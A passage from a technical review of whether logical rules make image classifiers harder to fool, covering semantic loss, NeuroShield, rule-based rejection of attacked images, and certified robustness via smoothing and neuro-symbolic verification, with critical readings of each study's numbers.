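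semantic loss = −ln Σ P(combination), over all combinations of outputs that satisfy the rule.

The rule "a stop sign is red and octagonal" involves three outputs. A draw breaks it only if "stop sign" comes out true while "red" or "octagon" comes out false, so

P(rule satisfied) = 1 − P(stop sign) × (1 − P(red) × P(octagon)).

Suppose the network gives "stop sign" 0.9, "red" 0.9 and "octagon" 0.2. The chance of satisfying the rule is 1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.18) = 0.262, and the loss is 1.34. If "octagon" rises to 0.9, the loss drops to 0.19. But if "stop sign" falls to 0.1 instead, the loss drops even further, to 0.09. A rule of the form "if A, then B" holds whenever A is false, so a network can satisfy it by never recognizing stop signs at all. The ordinary loss, which compares the answer with the correct label, has to prevent this. Training therefore minimizes the sum

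ordinary loss + w × semantic loss,

where the developer chooses the weight w.

Xu and colleagues present the penalty as a general way to make a network's outputs obey constraints, and report that it made networks much better at predicting structured answers such as rankings and paths. In image classification, it helped most when labels were scarce. With only 100 labelled MNIST digits, the rule "exactly one digit is correct" raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%, because the rule also applies to the unlabelled images. With labels for every training image, accuracy rose only from 99.34% to 99.36%. The penalty may therefore help little with traffic signs, where every training image has a label and the labels already determine which signs are red.

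After training, only the network's weights remain. Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues point out in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers* (2022) that a penalty for breaking the rules acts only on the training images and guarantees nothing about the rest of the input space. Even on the training images, the penalty need not reach zero. An attacker searches for nearby images on which the network behaves differently than it did in training.

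### NeuroShield

*NeuroShield* (Shafiee Sarvestani, Schmidt and Roohi, 2026) is the most direct recent test. It uses the full German traffic sign collection, which has 43 kinds of sign. An ordinary image network turns each picture into 512 numbers. One small output layer uses these numbers to classify the sign, and separate small networks use them to predict concepts such as its shape, color and icon. A table of rules lists the concepts that belong to each kind of sign. For example, the rule for a stop sign requires a red octagon with a white border.

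Two penalties enforce the table during training. The researchers call one of them a semantic loss, but it differs from the version above. It rewards the network for spreading its confidence evenly over all signs with the same listed concepts, such as all the speed limits. This pulls against the ordinary loss, which rewards confidence in the one correct limit. The other penalty compares the network's confidence in a sign with its confidence in that sign's concepts. In simplified form, without the adjustable weights on each concept, it is

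joint loss = −ln(P(shape) × P(color) × … / P(sign)),

or zero if the product is at least as large as P(sign). With 0.9 for "stop sign", 0.9 for "red" and 0.2 for "octagon", the loss is −ln(0.18/0.9) = 1.61. In preliminary experiments the researchers had penalized each concept separately, which had little effect on robustness.

They trained each network for ten epochs (passes through the training data) and attacked it with two methods, allowing each pixel to change by up to 8 of 255 levels. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes all the pixels in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the many-step attack that Chen and Zhao used, is usually stronger. Adversarial training used the same two methods. The results were:

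| Training | Unaltered images | Under FGSM | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.67% | 36.7% | 25.5% |
| FGSM images only | 96.5% | 45.0% | 35.0% |
| PGD images only | 4.5% | 43.6% | 38.65% |
| FGSM and unaltered images | 96.4% | 46.7% | 34.1% |
| PGD and unaltered images | 7.0% | 44.3% | 39.7% |
| Rules alone | 97.9% | 38.3% | 19.9% |
| Rules, FGSM and unaltered images | 98.2% | 63.1% | 42.68% |
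| Rules, PGD and unaltered images | 98.5% | 65.75% | 56.0% |

Rules alone did not help. Under PGD attack, the network trained with rules classified 19.9% of images correctly, compared with 25.5% for the ordinary network, and Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues conclude that symbolic logic by itself is not enough. Their main claim is that rules help when combined with training on PGD images. The network trained with both scored 56.0% under PGD, 17.35 points more than the one trained on PGD images alone.

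That baseline is broken, though. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so a network's accuracy under the worst attack can't exceed its accuracy on unaltered images. Yet this network is reported to name only 4.5% of unaltered signs correctly and to withstand attacks on 38.65%. Either the attack made the images easier for this network or something went wrong in the training or the measurement. The researchers suggest that strong adversarial signals distorted the network's representation of clean data, but adversarial training does not normally do this. The adversarially trained network that Gürel and colleagues tested without rules stayed accurate on unaltered signs and withstood attacks with the same budget on about 72% of images. Their task was easier, with only 12 types of sign, so that figure isn't directly comparable with the 56.0%, but it shows that a working baseline can be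 far better than the one in the table.

The FGSM rows are a fairer comparison because both networks recognize unaltered signs well. Adding the rules to training on FGSM and unaltered images raised accuracy by 16.4 points under FGSM but by only 8.6 under PGD, a stronger attack, from 34.1% to 42.68%. The gain might shrink further under an even stronger attack. Another variant, trained with a much larger FGSM budget, had 74% accuracy under FGSM and 25% under PGD.

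The strength of the PGD attack is hard to judge because the researchers give neither the number of steps nor the number of random restarts, and they did not use AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. When Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2022) attacked one of their models with 100 PGD steps and five restarts in *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, its accuracy was 45.4%, but AutoAttack reduced it to 39.4%. NeuroShield's table also gives only one figure per network, with no spread over repeated training runs, so a difference of five or six points, such as the apparent harm from rules alone, could be due to chance.

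An attacker gains little from knowing NeuroShield's rules, because it doesn't use them to classify signs. The concept networks run alongside the sign classifier, so an attacker only has to fool the classifier, whatever the concept networks output. An ordinary white-box attack is therefore close to an adaptive one if it is strong enough. Knowing the rules becomes important when a system also checks its outputs against them.

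### Using broken rules as an alarm

Melacci and colleagues studied both uses of rules several years earlier. Their classifiers give an image several labels, such as "zebra", "mammal" and "black stripes", and their rules connect the labels, for example "an animal that flies and lays eggs is a bird". Only 30% of the training images had any labels, so the rules could supply information missing from the labels.

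The researchers turned each rule into a penalty by multiplying probabilities. For the stop sign rule, the penalty would be P(stop sign) × (1 − P(red) × P(octagon)). This is the probability of breaking the rule, which also appears in the semantic loss. The researchers added the penalty during training and could also compute it for each new image. The system rejected an image as suspicious if its total penalty exceeded a threshold, which they set to reject about 10% of the unaltered images held back for tuning.

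Nobody trained these networks on attacked images, so the results show the effect of the rules without adversarial training. The table gives accuracy on seven animal species for networks in which the researchers retrained the last layers. The attacks are white-box, and a rejected attack counts as a correct answer:

| Use of the rules | Unaltered images | Untargeted AutoAttack method | Targeted AutoAttack method | Attack that respects the rules |
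|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 21.9% | 12.9% | 25.6% |
| Training only | 99.1% | 51.1% | 18.0% | 31.7% |
| Rejection only | 92.7% | 36.8% | 90.0% | 39.3% |
| Both | 93.2% | 66.6% | 97.3% | 60.7% |

Using the rules only during training raises accuracy by 5 to 29 points, depending on the attack. An attacker would choose the most effective attack, the targeted one, and against it the rules raised accuracy from 12.9% to 18.0%. When the researchers retrained only the final layer, the rules raised accuracy from 14.9% to 15.4%. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs of everyday objects and animals, they raised it from 26.0% to 28.3%. The effect is small, but this is a cleaner test of the logic than NeuroShield because the networks in each pair had the same labelled images.

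Rejection looks much better only when the attacker ignores the rules. The targeted attack pushes an image toward one wrong species without adjusting the related labels. The resulting labels contradict the rules, so the system catches nearly all of these images. Melacci and colleagues then designed an attack that adds the rule penalty to its objective. It searches for an image whose wrong labels agree with each other, such as a false "zebra" with false "black stripes". Accuracy with both defenses fell from 97.3% to 60.7%. The researchers acknowledge that this attack always gets past the check if the perturbation is large enough.

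Even 60.7% is probably too optimistic. The untargeted AutoAttack method searches better than the rule-respecting attack but ignores the rules. On the network with only its final layer retrained, AutoAttack reduced accuracy with both defenses to 47.8%, while the rule-respecting attack reduced it to 56.8%. An attack that combined the better search with the rule penalty should do more damage than either. Melacci and colleagues reply that attackers often won't have the domain knowledge. This may be true of specialized industrial rules, but attackers can easily look up common facts such as the color of a stop sign.

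Using the rules both in training and to reject attacked images also creates a conflict. Rejection works only if an attacked image tends to break a rule, but training teaches the network not to break rules. If the network learns to produce consistent labels even on attacked images, those images won't be rejected. Melacci and colleagues call such outputs strongly paired. They found this on CIFAR-100, where the rules only link each class to a broader category and successful attacks often produced a wrong class together with its matching category. On a third dataset, of objects and their parts, rejection worked better in networks that had not trained with the rules.

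### Logic or extra labels?

Teaching a network that a sign is an octagon differs from teaching it the rule that stop signs are octagons, but NeuroShield's training mixes the two. By the rules of logarithms, its joint loss (when it isn't zero) equals

−ln P(shape) − ln P(color) − … + ln P(sign).

The terms −ln P(shape) and −ln P(color) are the ordinary losses for training a network on shape and color labels. When the network predicts the right sign, the joint loss therefore has much the same effect as adding those labels, except that its last term also discourages overconfidence in the sign. The NeuroShield comparison doesn't include a control network with the same concept labels and adversarial training but no rule linking concepts to signs.

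Part-based models are the nearest substitute. Sitawarin and colleagues trained a network to mark which pixels belong to which part of an object, such as an animal's head, body, feet or tail. A second, very small network takes only this map of parts as input and classifies the object. The model therefore uses parts as intermediate concepts, but it has no logical rules. They trained it adversarially on three collections of photographs and tested it with AutoAttack, using the same budget as NeuroShield, 8 levels.

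On the main collection, about 24,000 photographs in 11 classes, an ordinary network of similar size scored 74.7% on unaltered images and 37.7% under attack. The best part-based model scored 86.5% and 39.2%. The researchers also used TRADES, a training method with a setting that exchanges accuracy on unaltered images for robustness. When they matched the models at about 91% on unaltered images, the ordinary network scored 7.7% under attack and the part-based model scored 24.1%, so a large gain in robustness is possible without any logic.

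To separate the effect of the part labels from that of the design, Sitawarin and colleagues trained the same model without the labels. It scored 78.1% on unaltered images and 39.9% under attack. Adding the labels raised accuracy on unaltered images by 8.4 points and slightly lowered accuracy under attack. The researchers conclude that most of the improvement comes from the labels, but this holds only for unaltered images. They had also deliberately chosen a model whose accuracy under attack was close to the ordinary network's, so the comparison could hardly have shown a benefit under attack. Because the test used plain adversarial training, it doesn't show how much of the 16-point gain with TRADES comes from the labels.

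Their attack tests are more convincing than NeuroShield's. The researchers tuned the ordinary network as well as their own, tried attacks aimed at the map of parts, and checked that accuracy fell below 2% when the attack budget was four times as large. They also tested part-based models without adversarial training, which scored about 95% on unaltered images but 0% under AutoAttack, the same as an ordinary network under attack. Extra labels, like NeuroShield's rules, seem to improve robustness only when combined with adversarial training.

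*Feature Averaging* (2024), a theoretical and experimental study of why gradient descent produces fragile networks, also found that more detailed labels improve robustness. This evidence makes extra labels a plausible explanation for NeuroShield's gain, though its labels differ from part maps. A part map adds information that the class label "dog" lacks, such as where the head is in each photograph. NeuroShield takes its concept labels from the sign's class, so every stop sign gets the same ones and they add no information about the individual image. The network can still learn from them which signs share features.

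Another part-based model, ROCK, does add rules. According to the survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024), ROCK scores an object's parts and then checks them against commonsense rules about how parts fit together, and its developers reported much better robustness than conventional defenses. ROCK applies those rules at prediction time, so its results don't show whether rules help when used only in training. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026) warns that one step in ROCK is not differentiable, which can block gradient-based attacks and make a model look more robust than it is.

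## What robustness can be proved for a network combined with rules?

The experiments so far are only as convincing as the attacks they used, whereas a proof covers every perturbation within a stated budget.

Many robustness proofs for neuro-symbolic systems have two stages. The first finds the lowest and highest probability that a permitted perturbation could give each concept. The second uses only these ranges and the rules to find the lowest and highest probability of the final answer. If the lowest probability is above one half, no permitted perturbation can change the answer.

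Suppose the first stage bounds the probability of "red" between 0.8 and 0.9 and that of "octagon" between 0.7 and 0.95. If the rule layer treats the two as independent, the probability of a red octagon is their product, which lies between 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. This range is wider than either input range because the uncertainties accumulate. Without the independence assumption, it would be wider still, from 0.5 to 0.9.

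The calculation is conservative because it combines the lowest value for "red" with the lowest value for "octagon", even though the perturbation that most reduces one may barely affect the other. The bound therefore holds even if an attack makes all the concepts fail together, a case that the accuracy proof for the road sign pipeline excluded. However, the calculation also fails to certify some answers that no attack could change.

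### Smoothing a network with noise

The first stage concerns ordinary neural networks and often uses randomized smoothing. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel of each, and averages the network's outputs. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. An attacker who alters the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so their average outputs can't differ much, however erratic the network is.

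Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning*, give the bound for a single concept. If g is its averaged probability and the attacker may make a change of L2 size C, then

Φ(Φ⁻¹(g) − C/σ) ≤ probability after the attack ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(g) + C/σ).

Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses that calculation. For a concept with an averaged probability of 0.9, noise of σ = 0.5 and a perturbation of size 0.25, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. Subtracting and adding 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 gives 0.78 and 1.78, so the averaged probability stays between Φ(0.78) = 0.78 and Φ(1.78) = 0.96.

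More noise gives a tighter bound but makes images harder to classify, which lowers accuracy on unaltered ones. The average uses a finite number of noisy copies, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%. It also covers only the smoothed network, so the system must keep averaging noisy copies after deployment.

The budgets are small. On a color image of 32 by 32 pixels, with pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker with an L2 budget of 1 can change every color value by 4.6 levels out of 255. The attacks on NeuroShield could change every value by up to 8 levels, which is an L2 size of up to 1.74 on an image of this size.

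### Rules with weights

For the second stage, Yang and colleagues use a Markov logic network as the rule layer. This is a list of logical rules, each with a weight that expresses how strongly the system should rely on it. The network considers every possible world, meaning every way of assigning "true" or "false" to all the statements. One world might be "stop sign: true, octagon: true, word STOP: false". Each world gets a score,

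score = e^(sum of the weights of the rules that hold in that world),

and its probability is its score divided by the total for all worlds. A world that breaks a rule becomes less probable but not impossible.

The perception networks' outputs also enter as weights. If a detector assigns probability p to a statement, every world in which the statement is true gets an additional weight of ln(p/(1 − p)). Without rules, the calculation returns p, so any change to a detector's probability comes from the rules.

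To see how a rule can produce a certificate, suppose an attack can move a classifier's probability for "stop sign" anywhere between 0.45 and 0.9. The classifier alone gets no certificate because 0.45 is below one half. A second detector looks for the word STOP, and an attack can move its probability anywhere between 0.7 and 0.95. The rule "a sign with the word STOP is a stop sign" has a weight of 2. With s for the classifier's probability and t for the word detector's,

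P(stop sign) = 7.39s / (7.39s + (1 − s) × (t + 7.39 × (1 − t))),

where 7.39 is e². The result rises with both s and t, so the worst case is s = 0.45 and t = 0.7, which gives 0.67. The best case gives 0.98. The whole range is above one half, so the system's answer has a certificate that the classifier's own answer lacks. This puts the redundancy argument into the form of a proof. A preventative rule, such as "a stop sign is an octagon", would not have helped.

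### Why certifying the rules is hard

That formula was short because two statements have only four possible worlds. With n statements there are 2ⁿ worlds, so the 25 networks in Yang and colleagues' road sign system give about 34 million. Adding up their scores is a counting problem in the class called #P. A standard example is counting the ways to make a logical formula true. Nobody knows a fast general method for the hardest problems in this class, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

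Yang and colleagues prove that certifying such a rule layer is at least as hard as this counting, by showing that a fast certification tool could also be used to count quickly. Such a tool would compute how far the answer's probability moves when someone changes a weight slightly. If all the worlds where the answer is true are given an extra, adjustable weight, the answer's probability follows an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 as that weight rises, and the curve is steepest where the probability is one half. Finding the steepest point with the tool reveals how much extra weight balances the worlds where the answer is true with those where it is false, and the original probability can be calculated from that amount.

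This result concerns the general problem, and a small set of rules can still be manageable. Yang and colleagues assume that the sums over worlds can be computed and derive a bound from them. The answer's probability is the sum over worlds in which the answer is true, divided by the sum over all worlds. A perturbation changes both sums, and Yang and colleagues calculate the bound as if an attacker could choose a different perturbation for each. A real attacker has to use the same perturbation for both, so the bound holds but is loose.

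To tighten the bound, the researchers penalize the imaginary attacker for every difference between the two choices. These penalties are Lagrange multipliers, a standard tool for optimization under constraints. Any set of penalties gives a valid bound, so the researchers can search for a good set and stop at any time. They search only penalties for which the worst case always lies at one end of a detector's range, which makes the worst case quick to find. On road signs, certification took 5.39 seconds per image.

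### What the sensing-reasoning pipeline achieved

Yang and colleagues call their system a sensing-reasoning pipeline. They tested it on the same 12 types of German traffic sign as Gürel and colleagues, with 13 additional detectors for attributes such as an octagonal border. The measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images on which the correct answer provably keeps a probability above one half. All certificates hold with at least 99.9% confidence. The researchers tried three noise levels, and the table gives the best result for each system:

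| L2 size of the perturbation | Smoothed network alone | With detectors and rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 90.8% | 96.0% |
| 0.25 | 88.4% | 91.0% |
| 0.50 | 73.2% | 75.5% |
| 1.00 | 61.7% | 62.5% |

The pipeline beats the baseline throughout, but its lead shrinks from 5.2 points to 0.8 as the attacker gets stronger. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the rules, because the baseline network learned only the types of sign, while the pipeline also contains 13 networks trained on attribute labels. Those labels could account for some of the gain, as they could for NeuroShield's. A fairer baseline would feed the outputs of the same 13 networks into an ordinary trained layer without rules.

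The lead looks much larger when the noise is too weak for the attack. With σ = 0.12 and a perturbation of 0.50, the single network has a certified accuracy of zero and the pipeline 73.2%. Yang and colleagues consider this case realistic because defenders easily underestimate attackers. The zero results from a limit of the sampling method. With 100,000 noisy copies, for example, sampling cannot prove that an average is above about 0.9999. This limits a single network's certificate to a little under four times σ, here 0.46, which is below the perturbation of 0.50. The pipeline's 73.2% is plausible because several detectors that each fall short of a certificate can still together support a certified answer.

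The pipeline's certified accuracy of 24.2% for a perturbation of 1.00 at the same noise level is harder to believe. C/σ is 8.3 here, so the smoothing bound allows even a concept with an averaged probability of 0.9999 to drop almost to zero. If every concept can take almost any value, the only answers left to certify are those that the rules would give for any image. In any case, a defender who expects such attacks can use more noise, and the pipeline's advantage is then the 0.8 points in the table.

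Yang and colleagues also tested their method on 4,810 news articles about nine companies. Three language networks extracted a share's price, its percentage change and whether it had gained. The rules link these facts, since the prices on two consecutive days determine the change. There was no good method for certifying the language networks, so the researchers skipped the first stage and assumed how far an attack could move the networks' outputs. Adding the rules raised certified accuracy from 99.7% to 100% for an assumed shift of 0.1, from 94.7% to 100% for 0.5, and from 38.4% to 58.8% for 0.9.

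These numbers don't fit the paper's definitions. A probability that can fall by 0.9 could drop to 0.1 or lower, so a network without rules could not have any certified answers at that setting, yet the reported figure is 38.4%. Presumably the researchers measured the shift on another scale. The experiment still suggests that arithmetic rules can correct misread prices, but it provides little evidence of how strong an attack on the text the rules would withstand.

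The researchers report similar gains on pictures of words, pictures of primates, and the MNIST and CIFAR-10 image datasets, for which they constructed rules by hand.

### Smoothing the whole pipeline

Exact counting limits how many rules a Markov logic network can use. *CARE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with variational inference, which approximates a complicated probability distribution with a simpler one. A second neural network produces this simpler distribution. Its nodes are statements, such as "panda" or "furry", and each rule connects the statements it contains. Training alternates between fitting this network to the current rule weights and adjusting those weights. The amount of computation then grows in proportion to the number of rules rather than exponentially.

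An approximation in the rule layer would normally undermine a two-stage proof. CARE avoids the difficulty by treating the detectors and the rule layer as a single classifier. The system adds noise to the image, runs the whole pipeline on each noisy copy and counts the final answers. If the most common answer has a share p₁ of the copies and the runner-up p₂, no perturbation of L2 size below

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

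can change the answer. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, R is 0.64. The certificate applies to whatever the pipeline actually computes, so a poor approximation can make the answers worse but can't invalidate the guarantee.

Zhang and colleagues compared certified accuracy with that of the best earlier certified defenses. The malware test uses the L0 norm, which counts how many features of a PDF file the attacker changes:

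| Task | Attacker's budget | Best earlier defense | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal photographs (AwA2) | L2 size 2.0 | 36.0% | 61.8% |
| Pictures of words (Word50) | L2 size 0.5 | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| German traffic signs | L2 size 0.4 | 83.3% | 84.4% |
| Malicious PDF files | 7 features | 22.6% | 54.5% |

The gain ranges from 1 point on traffic signs to almost 49 points on words, and the redundancy argument may explain the difference. The rules for words specify which letter stands at each position in each known word, so a misread letter often produces a string that isn't a known word, and the other letters show which word it should be. Traffic signs have fewer attributes, and some signs share nearly all of them. The traffic sign baseline was already above 83%, which also left less room for improvement.

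It is less clear whether the logic causes these gains. Zhang and colleagues argue that it does, because combining more prediction models without rules brings only a small gain. This makes it unlikely that the number of networks alone explains the result. But if all the models in such an ensemble are trained only to name the animal, they don't learn from labels such as "furry", as CARE's detectors do. In AwA2 those labels describe each species rather than each photograph, much like NeuroShield's, but they still provide information about what pandas have in common with other animals. The right comparison for the headline gains would be a network that learned the same attributes without rules.

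### Certifying a set of answers

A certificate can also cover a set of answers. *COLEP* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) builds on conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible labels and guarantees that it contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The guarantee assumes that new images resemble the ones used for calibration, which an attacker can prevent. COLEP uses smoothing to bound the outputs of the classifier and its concept detectors, carries the bounds through probabilistic circuits like those of Chen and Zhao, and calibrates with the worst-case values. The 90% guarantee then holds for every perturbation within the L2 budget, though the sets are larger. With 28 rules for traffic signs, 30 for CIFAR-10 and 187 for animals, COLEP's guaranteed coverage was higher than that of a smoothed baseline without rules, most clearly at the largest budget, 0.5. The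 baseline again lacked the concept detectors as well. COLEP's coverage also stayed above 90% under an adaptive attack on the whole pipeline. A single rule can still be too weak to reverse an error. In an example from the paper, an attack makes a classifier 90% sure that a speed limit sign is a stop sign, while the octagon detector correctly finds no octagon. At the rule weight used in the experiments, 1.5, the probability of a stop sign falls only to 67%.

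### Verifying a fixed program

These certificates all rely on random sampling and have a small chance of error. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) calculates the ranges directly. It studies systems such as the digit adder, in which a fixed program with strict rules computes the probability of an answer from the outputs of one or more networks.

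The central calculation, put as a yes-or-no question, has been proved NP^PP-complete, which means that no problem in the class NP^PP is harder. The difficulty comes from both searching for a solution and checking it. In the formula for the answer's probability, each concept's probability appears only to the first power, so the answer's probability is lowest when each concept's probability is at the top or bottom of its range. With n concepts, there are 2ⁿ such combinations to search. In an ordinary NP problem, such as a sudoku, a solution may be hard to find but is easy to check. Here, checking even one combination requires adding up probabilities over all possible worlds, and PP is the class of yes-or-no questions that depend on such sums.

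Developers can do the counting once, in advance, by compiling the rules into an arithmetic circuit. This network of additions, subtractions and multiplications can then compute the answer's probability for any image in a single pass. Each image would still need a search over combinations of ends. Manginas and colleagues avoid that search with a relaxation, a simplified calculation whose range always contains the true range but may be wider.

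An earlier version of the paper, *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (2025), illustrates this with a self-driving car. One network looks for a red light and for a car in front, and another decides whether to brake or accelerate. The rules require braking if there is a red light or a car in front, and exactly one of the two actions. Since the probabilities of braking and accelerating add up to 1, the circuit computes

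P(rules hold) = P(brake) + P(accelerate) × (1 − P(red light)) × (1 − P(car in front)).

With 0.7 for "brake", 0.6 for "red light" and 0.8 for "car in front", the result is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.724.

Suppose a perturbation can move "brake" between 0.6 and 0.9, "red light" between 0.5 and 0.7, and "car in front" between 0.7 and 0.9. "Accelerate" then lies between 0.1 and 0.4. The relaxation uses the lowest value of every part to get a lower bound of 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.603, and the highest values to get an upper bound of 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.96. The true range is narrower, 0.612 to 0.915, because the lower bound combines the lowest "brake" with the lowest "accelerate", which can't occur together, and the upper bound does the same with the highest values. The answer is still certified, because 0.603 is above one half.

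The networks also consist mostly of additions and multiplications, so the same interval arithmetic can run from the pixels to the final answer. Manginas and colleagues join the networks and the circuit into one computational graph and run an existing neural network verifier on it.

### Speed, tightness and the size of the perturbations

Manginas and colleagues tested how the method scales to larger programs by using sums of two to six MNIST digits. The digit reader was 98% accurate. They compared the relaxation with a hybrid that handles the network the same way but uses an exact solver for the rules. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001 of the full range, and each experiment had a 72-hour limit.

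The relaxation's running time grew far more slowly with the number of digits than the exact solver's, even though the relaxation could use only one processor thread and the solver up to 1,024. At the largest budget, the solver finished no sums of five or six digits. At the middle budget, it finished fewer than 5% of the six-digit sums. Marabou, a tool that verifies networks exactly, needed 314 seconds per image for the digit reader alone, without the addition.

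The speed cost very little precision at the middle budget, 0.001. The table gives the average range for the probability of the correct sum, and the share of sums with a certificate:

| Digits | Range, exact rules | Range, relaxation | Certified, exact rules | Certified, relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.871–0.981 | 0.871–0.982 | 90.60% | 90.60% |
| 3 | 0.815–0.972 | 0.815–0.974 | 86.17% | 86.11% |
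| 4 | 0.764–0.962 | 0.763–0.965 | 81.33% | 81.21% |
| 5 | 0.731–0.928 | 0.716–0.958 | 78.31% | 76.67% |

Longer sums are certified less often. If each digit independently has a 95.2% chance of being certified, two digits should both be certified 90.6% of the time, three 86.2%, four 82.1% and five 78.1%, which is close to what the exact solver found. The addition rule therefore gives no protection here, as expected. This experiment tests how well the verification method works, not whether rules make a system more robust.

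The driving experiment is closer to real use. Manginas and colleagues took 3,143 frames from dashcam videos, each 240 by 320 pixels, and trained one six-layer network to detect red lights and cars in front and another to choose the action. On test frames the networks were right 97.2% and 96.3% of the time. A frame counts as robust if the driving rules provably keep a probability above one half. The middle column converts the budget into the 255 brightness steps of an ordinary digital image, assuming pixel values from 0 to 1:

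| Largest change per pixel | In brightness steps | Certified frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.003 | 96.82% |
| 0.00005 | 0.013 | 92.68% |
| 0.0001 | 0.026 | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 0.13 | 6.21% |
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 0.00% |

Each frame took less than a tenth of a second. But all five budgets are smaller than one brightness step, the smallest change an ordinary image file can record. Attacks on traffic sign classifiers in earlier experiments used 4 to 32 steps. So the method is fast enough for a realistic system, but the guarantee it produced has no practical value yet.

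The certified share can be zero even if some frames have no successful attack. Interval arithmetic overestimates the possible change in every layer, and the excess builds up across a network trained without verification in mind. Treating the rules exactly gave nearly identical results because the driving circuit is tiny, so almost all of the looseness came from the neural network stage. Manginas and colleagues suggest tighter verification methods for the networks, and certified training, which trains a network to have narrow bounds.

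*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* reports that, in the first stage, estimating which values a network's layers can actually reach increased the certified perturbation size by a factor of up to 3.31 compared with related work. However, this makes the guarantee probabilistic. If the driving system benefited as much, the perturbation budget at which 82.64% of its frames are certified would still rise only to about a twelfth of a brightness step.

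### What a proof takes for granted

A certificate for the driving system guarantees that the outputs of two networks remain consistent with each other, not that the car drives safely. Suppose an attack hides a real red light from the detector and also makes the second network choose to accelerate. With probabilities of 0.05 for "red light", 0.05 for "car in front" and 0.95 for "accelerate", the formula gives a 91% probability that the system satisfies its rules (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.91), yet the car drives through a red light. The rules apply to the detector's outputs, and a proof about the rules can't establish that those outputs are correct. The same problem arises without an attacker if a concept has come to mean something other than its name suggests.

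Robustness can also be proved for a system whose rules are false. Among their examples of rules for German traffic signs, Kang and colleagues list "speed limit signs are square", but German speed limit signs are round. This may be only a slip in the text. If the software did use this rule, all the paper's theorems about worst-case bounds would still hold, but the system would tend to be less confident about real speed limit signs. Testing on labelled images might reveal the mistake through lower accuracy, but the certificate would not.

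Each certificate also covers only changes within its budget. A white sticker on a black part of a sign, covering six by six pixels of a color image, changes 108 values from 0 to 1. The L2 size of this change is 10.4, more than ten times the largest budget in Yang and colleagues' road sign experiment. Fog and glare also exceed these budgets because they change many pixels at once. The certificates therefore don't guarantee the 87.5% accuracy that Gürel and colleagues measured in experiments on stop signs with stickers.

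## Are neuro-symbolic models harder to fool than matched neural networks?

Many of the experiments described above gave the system with rules something the comparison system lacked, such as extra detectors or concept labels. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* comes closer to a fair comparison. Luke Richards and colleagues at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory published it in February 2025. For each task, they trained two kinds of model with the same type of perception network. In the neural model, trained layers turn the network's output into an answer, while in the neuro-symbolic model a program does this. Both learn only from the final answers.

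### How Scallop shortens its calculations

The programs are written in Scallop, a language of if-then rules that Li, Huang and Naik (2023) designed for training together with neural networks. The perception network supplies facts, such as "the first digit is a 1", each with a probability. A proof of an answer is a set of facts from which the rules derive that answer. In digit addition, the total 3 has four proofs: 0 + 3, 1 + 2, 2 + 1 and 3 + 0.

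An exact system includes every proof of an answer in its calculation, but the number of proofs grows quickly. For example, five digits can add up to 22 in 6,000 ways, each of which is a separate proof. Scallop therefore keeps only the k most probable proofs of each answer, where the developer chooses k, and computes the probability that at least one of them holds.

Suppose the network gives the first image 0.6 for "1" and 0.2 for "2", the second image 0.2 for "1" and 0.6 for "2", and each image 0.1 for "0" and 0.1 for "3". The proof 1 + 2 has a probability of 0.36, 2 + 1 has 0.04, and the other two have 0.01 each, so the exact probability that the digits add up to 3 is 0.42. Scallop would compute 0.36 with k = 1 and 0.41 with k = 3. Li and colleagues found that k = 3 is usually a good compromise between speed and learning.

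### Results on eight tasks

Richards and colleagues assume a white-box attacker who knows both the program and the network's weights. The attack changes the input in many small steps under an L∞ budget. The budget is 0.03 of the full range (about 8 of 255 levels) for the digits and CIFAR-10, and 0.001 for speech. Attacks at 0.03 fooled every leaf model on every image, so the researchers reduced the budget to 0.007 for leaves.

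Their attack success rate is the relative loss of accuracy:

attack success rate = (accuracy before the attack − accuracy under attack) / accuracy before the attack.

A model that drops from 80% to 60% has a rate of 0.25, and so does one that drops from 40% to 30%. The rate can therefore make a poor model look as good as a much better one. The last two columns of the table avoid this by converting the rates back into accuracy under attack, which is the original accuracy times (1 − attack success rate). "NN" stands for the neural model and "NeSy" for the neuro-symbolic one, with ranges where the result depends on k:

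| Task | Unaltered, NN | Unaltered, NeSy | Success rate, NN | Success rate, NeSy | Under attack, NN | Under attack, NeSy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 98.4% | 98.6% | 0.080 | 0.045–0.049 | 90.5% | 93.8–94.2% |
| Sum of three digits | 97.5% | 97.8% | 0.181 | 0.066–0.067 | 79.9% | 91.2–91.3% |
| Sum of five digits | 28.3% | 96.3–96.8% | 0.991 | 0.104–0.113 | 0.3% | 85.9–86.3% |
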